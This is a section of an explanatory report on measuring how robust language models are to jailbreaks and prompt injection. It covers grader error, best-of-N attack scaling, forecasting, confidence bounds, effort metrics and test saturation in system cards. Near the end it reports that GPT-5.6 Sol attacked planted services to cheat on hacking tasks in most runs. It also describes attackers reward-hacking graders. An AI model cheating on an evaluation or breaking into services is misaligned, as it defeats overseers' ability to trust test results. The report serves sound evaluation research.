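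An action check doesn't have to interpret language, but it needs a precise definition of the action. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which people attacked AI agents, and an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The paper's totals include every attack that achieved the attacker's goal, so they can include attacks that didn't count in the contest. The automatic check was also wrong in some cases, and human judges had to rule on appeals.

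### Replies that comply but don't help

By early 2024, many papers were reporting jailbreaks with success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) doubted these figures in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into a little-spoken language worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The model did not refuse, but its answers were generally too vacuous or incoherent to be useful to an attacker.

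Their grader, StrongREJECT, is a language model with scoring instructions. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the ratings for how convincing and how specific the reply is run from 0 to 1. A fairly convincing reply (0.75) with few specifics (0.25) scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that agrees enthusiastically but then gives only nonsense.

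To test the grader, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies from four models to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and took the median rating as correct. In the table, a positive average error means the grader rated attacks as more successful, on average, than the people did. The last column compares the grader's and the people's rankings of how well the jailbreak methods worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

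| Grader | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked whether the reply is a refusal | +0.354 | −0.291 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Judging attacks by whether the response contained a refusal phrase overstated their success by almost half the scoring scale. It also tended to rank the more harmful attacks lower, so a developer that relied on it might have worked on the wrong attacks first.

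Souly and colleagues explain the exaggeration by showing that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreak methods to a model without safety training, which would have answered without a jailbreak. The methods that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers in this one. The same methods also lowered GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. Cunningham and colleagues later measured a similar loss in Claude Opus 4.

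A score based on usefulness partly measures capability. If a developer trains a more capable model that is vulnerable to exactly the same attacks, its answers will be more specific and it will look less robust. Reporting the refusal rate separately from the usefulness of the remaining answers would show whether the model refused less often or gave more useful answers when it didn't refuse.

### How often graders agree with people

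In recent measurements, agreement between automated graders and people ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance, partly because researchers have tested the graders on very different material. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared GPT-4's verdicts on 100 replies with the majority vote of three people, and they matched on 96. But these replies were easy to judge, since the three people almost always agreed with each other.

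The cases in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) were harder. On 288 replies, GPT-5-mini agreed with one annotator 82.3% of the time and with the other 81.2%, while the annotators agreed with each other only 76.0% of the time. This doesn't show that the grader is more reliable than people, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the grader always agrees with one of them. On the replies where the annotators agreed, GPT-5-mini matched them about 92% of the time. That is good, but an 8% error rate is very large compared with an attack success rate of 1%.

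The choice of grader can greatly change the result. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three graders' labels for conversations with the agreed labels of two doctoral students in cybersecurity. The graders' F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a grader finds with the share of its flags that are correct, were 86%, 66% and 62%. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent graders differed by about 30% in the attack success rates they gave for the same two models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) ran two popular graders on 5.3 million replies. Their success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points depending on the attack, and by up to 24 depending on the model.

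*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automated graders. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, then had people label 6,642 replies that a small version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. The researchers then tried four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these graders did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. HarmBench's grader got 45% right on one model's replies to undisguised harmful requests and 58% on another's.

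This doesn't mean graders in general are no better than chance, because one grader had already flagged every reply in the study, which left out the plain refusals that make up most of a real test. The four graders were also fairly old and small. But the human labels were lenient, since they recorded whether the model tried to comply and not whether its answer would work, and this makes the 22% more striking. A grader can do very well on obvious refusals and still be unreliable on doubtful replies. If most attacks fail, the success rate depends largely on how the grader judges those doubtful replies.

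### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A developer can correct a success rate if it knows how often its grader is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader catches (the same thing as a filter's recall), and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Together they determine what the developer observes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

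Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1.5% false positive rate marks 2% of attacks as successful. The true success rate is (2 − 1.5) / (90 − 1.5), or about 0.56%. Out of 10,000 attacks, the grader marks 200 as successful, of which about 51 are real successes and about 149 are false positives. It also misses about 6 real successes.

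Lee and colleagues show that raw scores are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For the grader in this example, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 13%. Most developers hope for a rate well below that, where the raw score makes a model look less robust than it is. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gives a related warning that its automatic labels for simulated conversations may be less precise for rare behaviors.

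The correction assumes that the error rates are known and stable. To estimate them, a developer needs replies that both people and the grader have judged. If the grader wrongly flags 3 of 200 harmless replies, the best estimate of its false positive rate is 1.5%, but values from about 0.3% to 4.3% are plausible. The true success rate in the example could then be from zero to about 1.9%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 labeled answers give an interval slightly narrower than ten percentage points, which would be far too wide for a success rate near 1%.

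Stability is harder to guarantee, because a grader may treat two models differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with exam questions. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity minus its false positive rate was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Sharing one calibration between models can make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

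Errors by an automated grader can exaggerate the difference between two models in a safety test. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's prompts. They estimated from a graph that an automated grader had scored o1 at 87.5% and Claude at 78.9%, a gap that chance would rarely produce. When people checked the verdicts, the scores were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The grader had underestimated both models, but Claude by much more.

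### Why large budgets need very accurate graders

Grader errors add up when an attacker has many attempts, because one flagged reply makes the whole scenario count as a failure. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success among 100 harmless replies is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The table shows how often a model that never gives harmful help would appear to fail.

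| False positive rate | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

This is why OpenAI adds a caveat about high attacker budgets in GPT-5.6's multiturn jailbreak test. A false positive rate of 0.01% would keep the error at 1% of scenarios over 100 attempts. But to confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless replies and find no false flags.

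These figures assume that the grader's errors are independent. Replies within a scenario often resemble each other, so false flags probably cluster in a few scenarios, which would make the true figures lower. The true figures would be higher if the attacker searches for replies the grader will flag.

### Attacks that fool the grader

An attacker that learns from a grader's verdicts may learn to fool the grader instead of the model, which researchers call reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues saw it when they trained an attacker against a defense called StruQ. The attacker raised its score by exploiting language models' tendency to repeat text, which revealed nothing meaningful about the defense.

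Grader mistakes can also inflate the success rate of an attacker that isn't learning, because every attempt in a best-of-N attack gives the grader another chance to wrongly flag a reply as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a best-of-N attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request and, in one comparison, had the highest raw success rate of all the attacks. It ranked last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were actually harmful.

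False successes can also hide real weaknesses. If an attack program stops at the first reply the grader flags, and that reply is harmless, the program records a false success and stops looking for a real one. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request.

The model's style can also mislead a grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found that adding an apology to a reply shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. It also cites work by Panfilov and colleagues on models that give harmful-sounding but deliberately wrong answers. A grader would count such an answer as a successful attack, although it might be useless to the attacker.

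The simplest remedy is to have people check the grader's verdicts. Nasr and colleagues verified all their successful attacks by hand. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies for each new attack or defense. That is enough to expose a badly broken grader but too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.5%. If a grader flags 200 of 10,000 replies, people can read all 200 and remove the false successes. Missed successes are much harder to find. In the earlier example, there were about 6 among the 9,800 unflagged replies, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain none.

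Another remedy is a panel of graders. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, required four of five graders to agree, and this panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes flagged during the attacks, depending on the campaign. But graders may make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong by human standards. Its four graders were similar kinds of model, so a more varied panel might do better. The graders' independence from the model under test also matters. *Say It Differently* tested Qwen models, so it used GPT-4.1 as its main grader even though another Qwen model agreed slightly better with people.

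When the forbidden outcome is an action or an exact piece of text, a program can often judge whether the attack succeeded, instead of a language model. If the program checks the log for a reservation, an attacker can't change the result by claiming that one was made. This makes many prompt injection results easier to trust than jailbreak results, because no simple program can determine whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone build a weapon.

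### Noise from the rest of the test

A perfect grader would still leave other sources of error. Beyer and colleagues argue that noise enters at three stages: the choice of prompts, the attack algorithm, and the generation and grading of replies. Most public jailbreak sets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often test on a subset without explaining how they chose it.

Small technical details can matter as much as the choice of attack. When Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama 2, it succeeded 91% of the time if they correctly handled an invisible space at the start of the model's reply, and 63% if they didn't. On a newer Llama model, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on reasonable choices about formatting, filtering and numerical precision. It fell to 47% without the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message).

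How a model generates its replies also affects whether an attack succeeds. Many researchers make the model choose the most likely next word every time, which removes the usual randomness. A model that appears safe under this setting may still sometimes give harmful replies in ordinary use.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that automated graders, though imperfect, are the only practical option at scale, and that machine learning has often advanced despite flawed measurements. A developer with an internal benchmark can avoid some of this noise by keeping the prompts, settings and grader the same when it compares two of its own models. That doesn't help if the grader scores the new model differently because of its writing style, so the developer should check the grader against human judgments again for each new model.

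## Turning outcomes into a robustness score

After grading, the developer has a grid of results, with a row for each scenario and a column for each attempt. The developer can turn the grid into one number in several ways, and the same model can look excellent or poor depending on the method.

### Three scores from one set of results

Suppose a test has m scenarios with k attempts at each. Then:

- attack success rate per attempt = successful attempts / (m × k)
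- attack success rate within k attempts = scenarios with at least one success / m
- worst-case defender success over k attempts = 1 − attack success rate within k attempts

The library's assistant, which failed on 6 of 200 attempts spread over 5 of 40 scenarios, scores 3%, 12.5% and 87.5%.

Researchers call both of the first two measures "attack success rate". Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that the within-k version is a fraction of requests, not of responses, so it rises with the number of attempts even if the attack gets no better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing attack success rates that aren't comparable.

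OpenAI uses more than one of these scores in the GPT-6 Astra system card. Astra's 99.79% robustness to GPT-Red's indirect injections is an average per query. For Gray Swan's curated attacks, OpenAI reports the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts, which fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Much of the gap between Astra's 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks and 0.21% on GPT-Red's comes from measuring one within 15 attempts and the other per query. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, 8.5% within 15 attempts would be about 0.6% per attempt.

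### From one attempt to many

That conversion uses a short formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent and all have the same p, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

chance of at least one success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21% per query, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent queries is about 19%. At the earlier rate of 3.77%, it is 98%.

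The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts may not be. An adaptive attacker learns from its failures, so its chances improve faster than the formula predicts. Attempts that are too similar improve the chances more slowly than predicted. If a tester sends the same prompt 100 times to a model that always picks the most likely next word, the 100 attempts count as only one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for repetition by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. The median ratio in the paper's main experiments was between 0.97 and 1.00.

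A developer that has already made more than k attempts at a scenario can skip the formula and count. If s of its n attempts succeeded, the chance that a random k of them include at least one success is

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 2 of 100 attempts succeeded, a random 10 of them include a success 19% of the time.

### What an average hides

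The formula applies to one scenario at a time, so using the average p of a whole test gives the wrong answer if p differs between scenarios. In the table, both models have an average success rate of 1% per attempt, but Model A has p = 1% in every scenario, while Model B has p = 2% in half of them and p = 0 in the rest.

| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, model A | Scenarios broken, model B |
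|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The two models have the same results on one attempt but very different results on 1,000. A scenario can only break once, so further attempts on a broken scenario add nothing, and all of model B's successes fall in the same half of the scenarios. For a given average risk per attempt, uneven risk across scenarios lowers the share that break within k attempts. The 19% calculated for Astra is therefore a maximum if the attempts are independent.

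The two models also need different repairs. Model B's developer can look for what the vulnerable scenarios have in common, such as a particular tool or file type, but Model A's developer has no such clue. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario, or at least the share of scenarios broken at several budgets, would let readers tell the two cases apart.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

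Hughes, Price and colleagues measured this growth on the leading models of the time in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text, and people reviewed every response that the automated grader flagged. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 altered versions of each request, 41% of the requests got a harmful response, and with 10,000 versions, 78% did. For GPT-4o, 89% of the requests got a harmful response with 10,000 versions.

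A model that refuses a harmful request once can still comply when the same request is repeated. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2, an old open model, on 50 harmful requests at a default level of randomness. None succeeded when asked once. When each was asked 100 times in its original wording, a grader with StrongREJECT's instructions counted at least one success for half of the requests, and a search for refusal phrases counted at least one for all of them. The figure depends on the grader, but a single refusal is clearly weak evidence of how the model will respond to the next 99 attempts.

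Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted their results well:

−log(attack success rate within N attempts) ≈ a × N⁻ᵇ

When most requests have broken, the left side is close to the share that still hold. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves that share.

This was puzzling because the chance that a single request holds is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to variation in p between requests. Easy requests break early, and progress slows because those that remain have smaller and smaller values of p. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if, near zero, the density of requests with success chance p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but it fits this explanation.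 Every request broke within the budget, so no hard requests remained to slow the curve, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

Attack success curves can cross because they rise at different speeds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared random text changes with a model trained to write attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained model did better on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained model on 75%.

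An unequal budget can also reverse a ranking. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a fixed story template by 32 percentage points on the open model Vicuna. But the rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per request and the template had one. When both had at most five, the template led by 50 points. (The researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.)

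### Forecasting large budgets from small samples

Running 10,000 attempts on every scenario takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to predict the result from perhaps 100. The obvious method, estimating p for each scenario and putting it into the formula, tends to underestimate the risk. A scenario with no successes in 100 attempts gets p = 0, so its predicted risk stays at zero for any number of attempts.

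The other common method is to extend a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Hughes and colleagues used it to predict success rates at up to 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this method often predicts badly from small samples. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also start to follow a power law only after more attempts than the test included.

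Both Kazdan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues instead estimate how p is distributed across scenarios. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best explains the number of successes in each scenario. A scenario with no successes then counts as one whose p is probably small, not as one whose p is zero. In the version that Feng and colleagues prefer, the forecast is

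share still holding at N ≈ share still holding at n × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve. If 40% of scenarios still hold after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should hold after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attacker, model and grader, using 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In their worst case, the true rate was 89%, their forecast was 83%, and the obvious method gave 67%.

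Kazdan and colleagues also suggest using more of the test attempts on scenarios that haven't broken yet. Over many attempts, it hardly matters whether a scenario's p is 25% or 75%, because it will break almost immediately either way, but the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 matters a great deal. In simulations, this strategy helped most when a few scenarios were much harder than the rest, though the researchers had difficulty isolating its benefit on real data.

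Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, later challenged the power law. Biroli attacked two open Qwen models with random noise, making 10,000 attempts on each of 400 prompts. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, rather than staying constant. Biroli then fitted a five-parameter model to results from up to 100 attempts per prompt and used it to forecast the share of prompts on which the attack would still fail at larger budgets. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta method that Feng and colleagues use.

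Biroli also found that a small set of prompts distorts the end of the curve. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly all the other prompts, the curve describes only the hardest one, and the success rate appears to rise faster. With 400 prompts, any claim about the last fraction of a percent is unreliable. The experiments covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the five-parameter model would work on a frontier system.

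Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how dangerous the worst of 90,000 different queries to a model will be if the developer has tested only 900. They estimated the chance of a harmful response to each test query, log-transformed the ten highest values, fitted a line to them and extended it. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a problem is likely to appear at all, but if the forecast is 1%, the true value could still be 0.1% or 10%.

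All these methods assume that future attempts will resemble the ones in the sample. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers that learn from earlier attempts, and Jones and colleagues consider only attackers that don't adapt. The forecasts therefore apply only to attackers who keep doing the same thing for longer, and a determined attacker would probably do more than that.

### Reading a zero

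A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't show that p is zero. If p is the chance of success per attempt, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no breaks in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is about 0.3%. If p were any higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one break. But if p is 0.3%, an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no breaks is therefore good evidence of robustness only against attackers who make far fewer attempts than the test did.

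The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 20 repeats of 50 scenarios, and the model fails either almost every time or never in each scenario. The repeats add almost no information, so the developer effectively has 50 trials. The upper bound on the share of new scenarios in which the model would fail is then about 6%, 20 times the bound for 1,000 independent trials.

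Most tests fall somewhere in between. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (r − 1)ρ, where r is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 repeats and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 trials count as about 345 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.9%. The developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no breaks, because every outcome is the same, so they have to estimate it from earlier models that did break or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a statistical framework called HiBayES for evaluations with this kind of hierarchical structure.

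The 16,600 failed attack emails in OpenAI's test of its "dots" agents came from 100 simulated runs. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.02% if the emails were independent, but about 3% if all the emails in a run tended to succeed or fail together.

Repeating a test more times can't make up for a lack of variety. In a test of whether models would misbehave without any attacker, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted two services that it could have broken into to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this provides "limited evidence about other tasks", since the test covered only two services. Similarly, either bound in the 1,000-trial example applies only to attacks like those sampled. If all of them were planted catalogue reviews, the result provides no evidence about instructions hidden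 in a borrower's note, and no confidence interval accounts for that gap.

### Effort as a measure

Whether anyone has broken a model stops being informative once the attack budget is large enough. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that all 13 models broke at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them. Testers can also measure how much work a break takes, in expert hours, queries or dollars.

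The best-known figures in hours come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each. They needed 10 minutes for the first model, using a publicly known weakness. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

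The difference between subjects can be almost as large. Davies gives the example of one model that took about five hours to break on narrow biological requests and 10 minutes on others. A developer that publishes only its time for biology may be describing by far the strongest part of its defenses. Davies also reported that times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

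A success rate can miss how much effort an attack took to develop. AISI's experts took 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as the other, but the two finished jailbreaks worked about equally well. Judged only by the success rates of those finished attacks, the models would have looked equally weak. The extra hours matter because they discourage casual attackers and give the developer more time to notice and close a suspicious account.

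Queries are easier to count than hours, and a program can send them continuously. Feng and colleagues inverted their forecast to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of the requests. In three cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Multiplying the number of queries by the price per query gives a cost in dollars. Hughes and colleagues spent only $9 on 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o and broke half of the requests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI ranks models by the cost of a reliable jailbreak.

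"Reliable" matters here because a first break may be a fluke. When Hughes and colleagues retried prompts that had worked once, they got a harmful response only about 20% of the time. AISI uses a much stricter standard, counting the hours until a universal jailbreak gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Effort figures depend heavily on who is testing. AISI's red-teamers do this work full time, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. A team that has broken the previous version of a model also starts with ideas a newcomer lacks. Tools can cut the time, as the highlighting tool did for the contractors who attacked Redwood Research's injury classifier. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours measured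 before then may overstate how long the same models would take to break now.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the statistics support this. If an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work, and a single search takes seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time runs from about 2 hours to about 280. Two equally robust models would show a gap as large as the one between AISI's two models only roughly 5% of the time, but a single search on each model couldn't reliably distinguish five hours from ten.

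Counting hours without a successful attack has the same limits as counting failed attempts. If every hour had the same chance of success, the roughly 3,000 unsuccessful hours in the test of Anthropic's prototype constitutional classifiers would imply that a successful attack takes at least 1,000 hours on average. But each participant spent only about 16 hours, so the group might have missed a jailbreak that would take one person 100 hours of accumulated learning.

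## Saturation, retirement and comparison over time

Most robustness tests become less useful the longer developers use them. A test is saturated when recent models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

### How a test saturates

Suppose the company behind the library's assistant starts with 1,000 malicious reviews, and 300 of them succeed. It trains the next version on similar reviews, and only 40 succeed. After another round of training, the grader counts 5 successes. The staff read these 5 cases and find that the borrower had asked for the book in 3 of them. Even a perfect assistant would therefore score 99.7% on this test, and the real failure rate is now lower than the grader's error rate.

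OpenAI calls this kind of limit a "noise ceiling" and believes recent models are approaching it on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Grader and label errors also affect its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hate speech, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translations.

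Chance also matters more when scores are near the maximum. To reliably tell a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%, a developer would need about 23,000 test cases per model, and many categories have far fewer. OpenAI's published scores for extremism, such as 92.5%, 96.2% and 98.1%, are consistent with a test set of only 53 conversations. If that is the right size, the fall from 100% for GPT-5.4 to 92.5% for GPT-5.5 came from four failed conversations, and two equally safe models would differ that much about 12% of the time.

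OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced that the company was retiring a saturated test, the Standard set of requests for disallowed content. Recent models handled it almost perfectly, and OpenAI wrote that it no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. The card reported results on both the Standard set and its replacement, the Production Benchmarks, which use harder and longer conversations. The new test could still separate models, for example by showing a statistically significant decline on threatening hate speech from GPT-4o to GPT-5's faster version.

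OpenAI's old jailbreak test, an adaptation of StrongREJECT, lasted a little longer. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored between 99.5% and 99.9% on the test's four categories. OpenAI then removed the prompts that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. In March 2026 it replaced the test with the multiturn jailbreak test.

Removing easy prompts makes a chart easier to read but adds little information. Suppose every model passes the same 900 of 1,000 prompts, and model A fails 10 of the other 100 while model B fails 20. The scores are 99% and 98% on the full set, and 90% and 80% on the filtered one. The gap grows from 1 to 10 percentage points, but the numbers of failures are the same. The developer also won't notice if a later model starts failing some of the 900 removed prompts.

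### OpenAI's tool-based prompt injection tests

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, reported two tests of indirect prompt injection. One planted instructions in simulated email connectors, which link a model to a user's email, and the other in the results of function calls, which let a model use other software. The score on the email test rose in one release from 57.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 99.7% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

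Both tests used attacks held out from OpenAI's training data, so the model had not seen them but had trained on others from the same collection. OpenAI warned that the results didn't show how well its models would generalize to new attacks. It repeated the warning in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) but left it out of later cards, without explaining whether the tests had changed.

OpenAI seems to have later called the email test "Connectors". The table shows the share of attacks that each model withstood, according to four successive system cards. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are the "Thinking" versions.

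| Model | December 2025 card | March 2026 card | April 2026 card | July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.1% | 78.1% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | | | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | | 100% |

By July, the test could no longer separate GPT-5.5 from any of the three GPT-5.6 models, which all scored at least 99.9%. OpenAI therefore added a set called "Search and Function-Calling", with largely the same format but stronger attacks. Its results were very different:

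| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (March) | 100% | 99.6% | 97.8% | |
| Connectors (July) | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Search and Function-Calling (July) | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

GPT-5.1 withstood every attack in the old function-call test and fewer than half of those in the new set. The new set also covers search, so its stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. But 100% on the old test didn't mean that GPT-5.1 was robust to prompt injection through tools. The old test also ranked the three older models in the opposite order from the new set. In March, OpenAI described GPT-5.4's 97.8% as a slight regression, although GPT-5.4 was the most robust of the three against the stronger attacks.

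Running the old test again would not have revealed GPT-5.1's weakness, because only different or stronger attacks could expose it.

In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI retired the new set after two months, along with Connectors, because both were "saturated by recent models". It replaced them with the direct and indirect injection tests that use GPT-Red, but described the direct test as saturated too, with Astra at 99.99%. In the same card, contest attacks curated by Gray Swan still succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts.

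A test can still be useful for comparing models when scores reach 99.99%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and Astra on about 0.01%, so failures fell roughly fivefold. On 100,000 attacks, that would be about 50 failures against 10, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison would still work if the grader made far fewer than one mistake in 10,000, which is plausible when a program only has to check whether a PIN appears in the reply. A test with 500 attacks and a language model as its grader would have stopped being useful for this at much lower scores.

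### Why scores from different cards don't line up

GPT-5.1's Connectors score fell from 81.1% to 64.9% in four months, although OpenAI was no longer presenting GPT-5.1 as a new model. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It also takes comparison figures from recent versions of older models, so GPT-5.1 itself may have changed. OpenAI doesn't say in the cards which of these changes caused the fall.

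Such changes can erase most of an apparent improvement. In March, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on requests about nonviolent crime and GPT-5.2 scored 92.3%, a difference OpenAI called a statistically significant improvement. In April, GPT-5.4 still scored 100%, but GPT-5.2 scored 99.3%, which reduced the gap from 7.7 percentage points to 0.7.

One model name can cover several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card on that model's August update, lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 60.4%, 79.7% and 82.7% on gore. Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were also in use at once, the August version in ChatGPT and the July version in the coding tool Codex. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to match how most people use the models, and a higher setting might have given different results.

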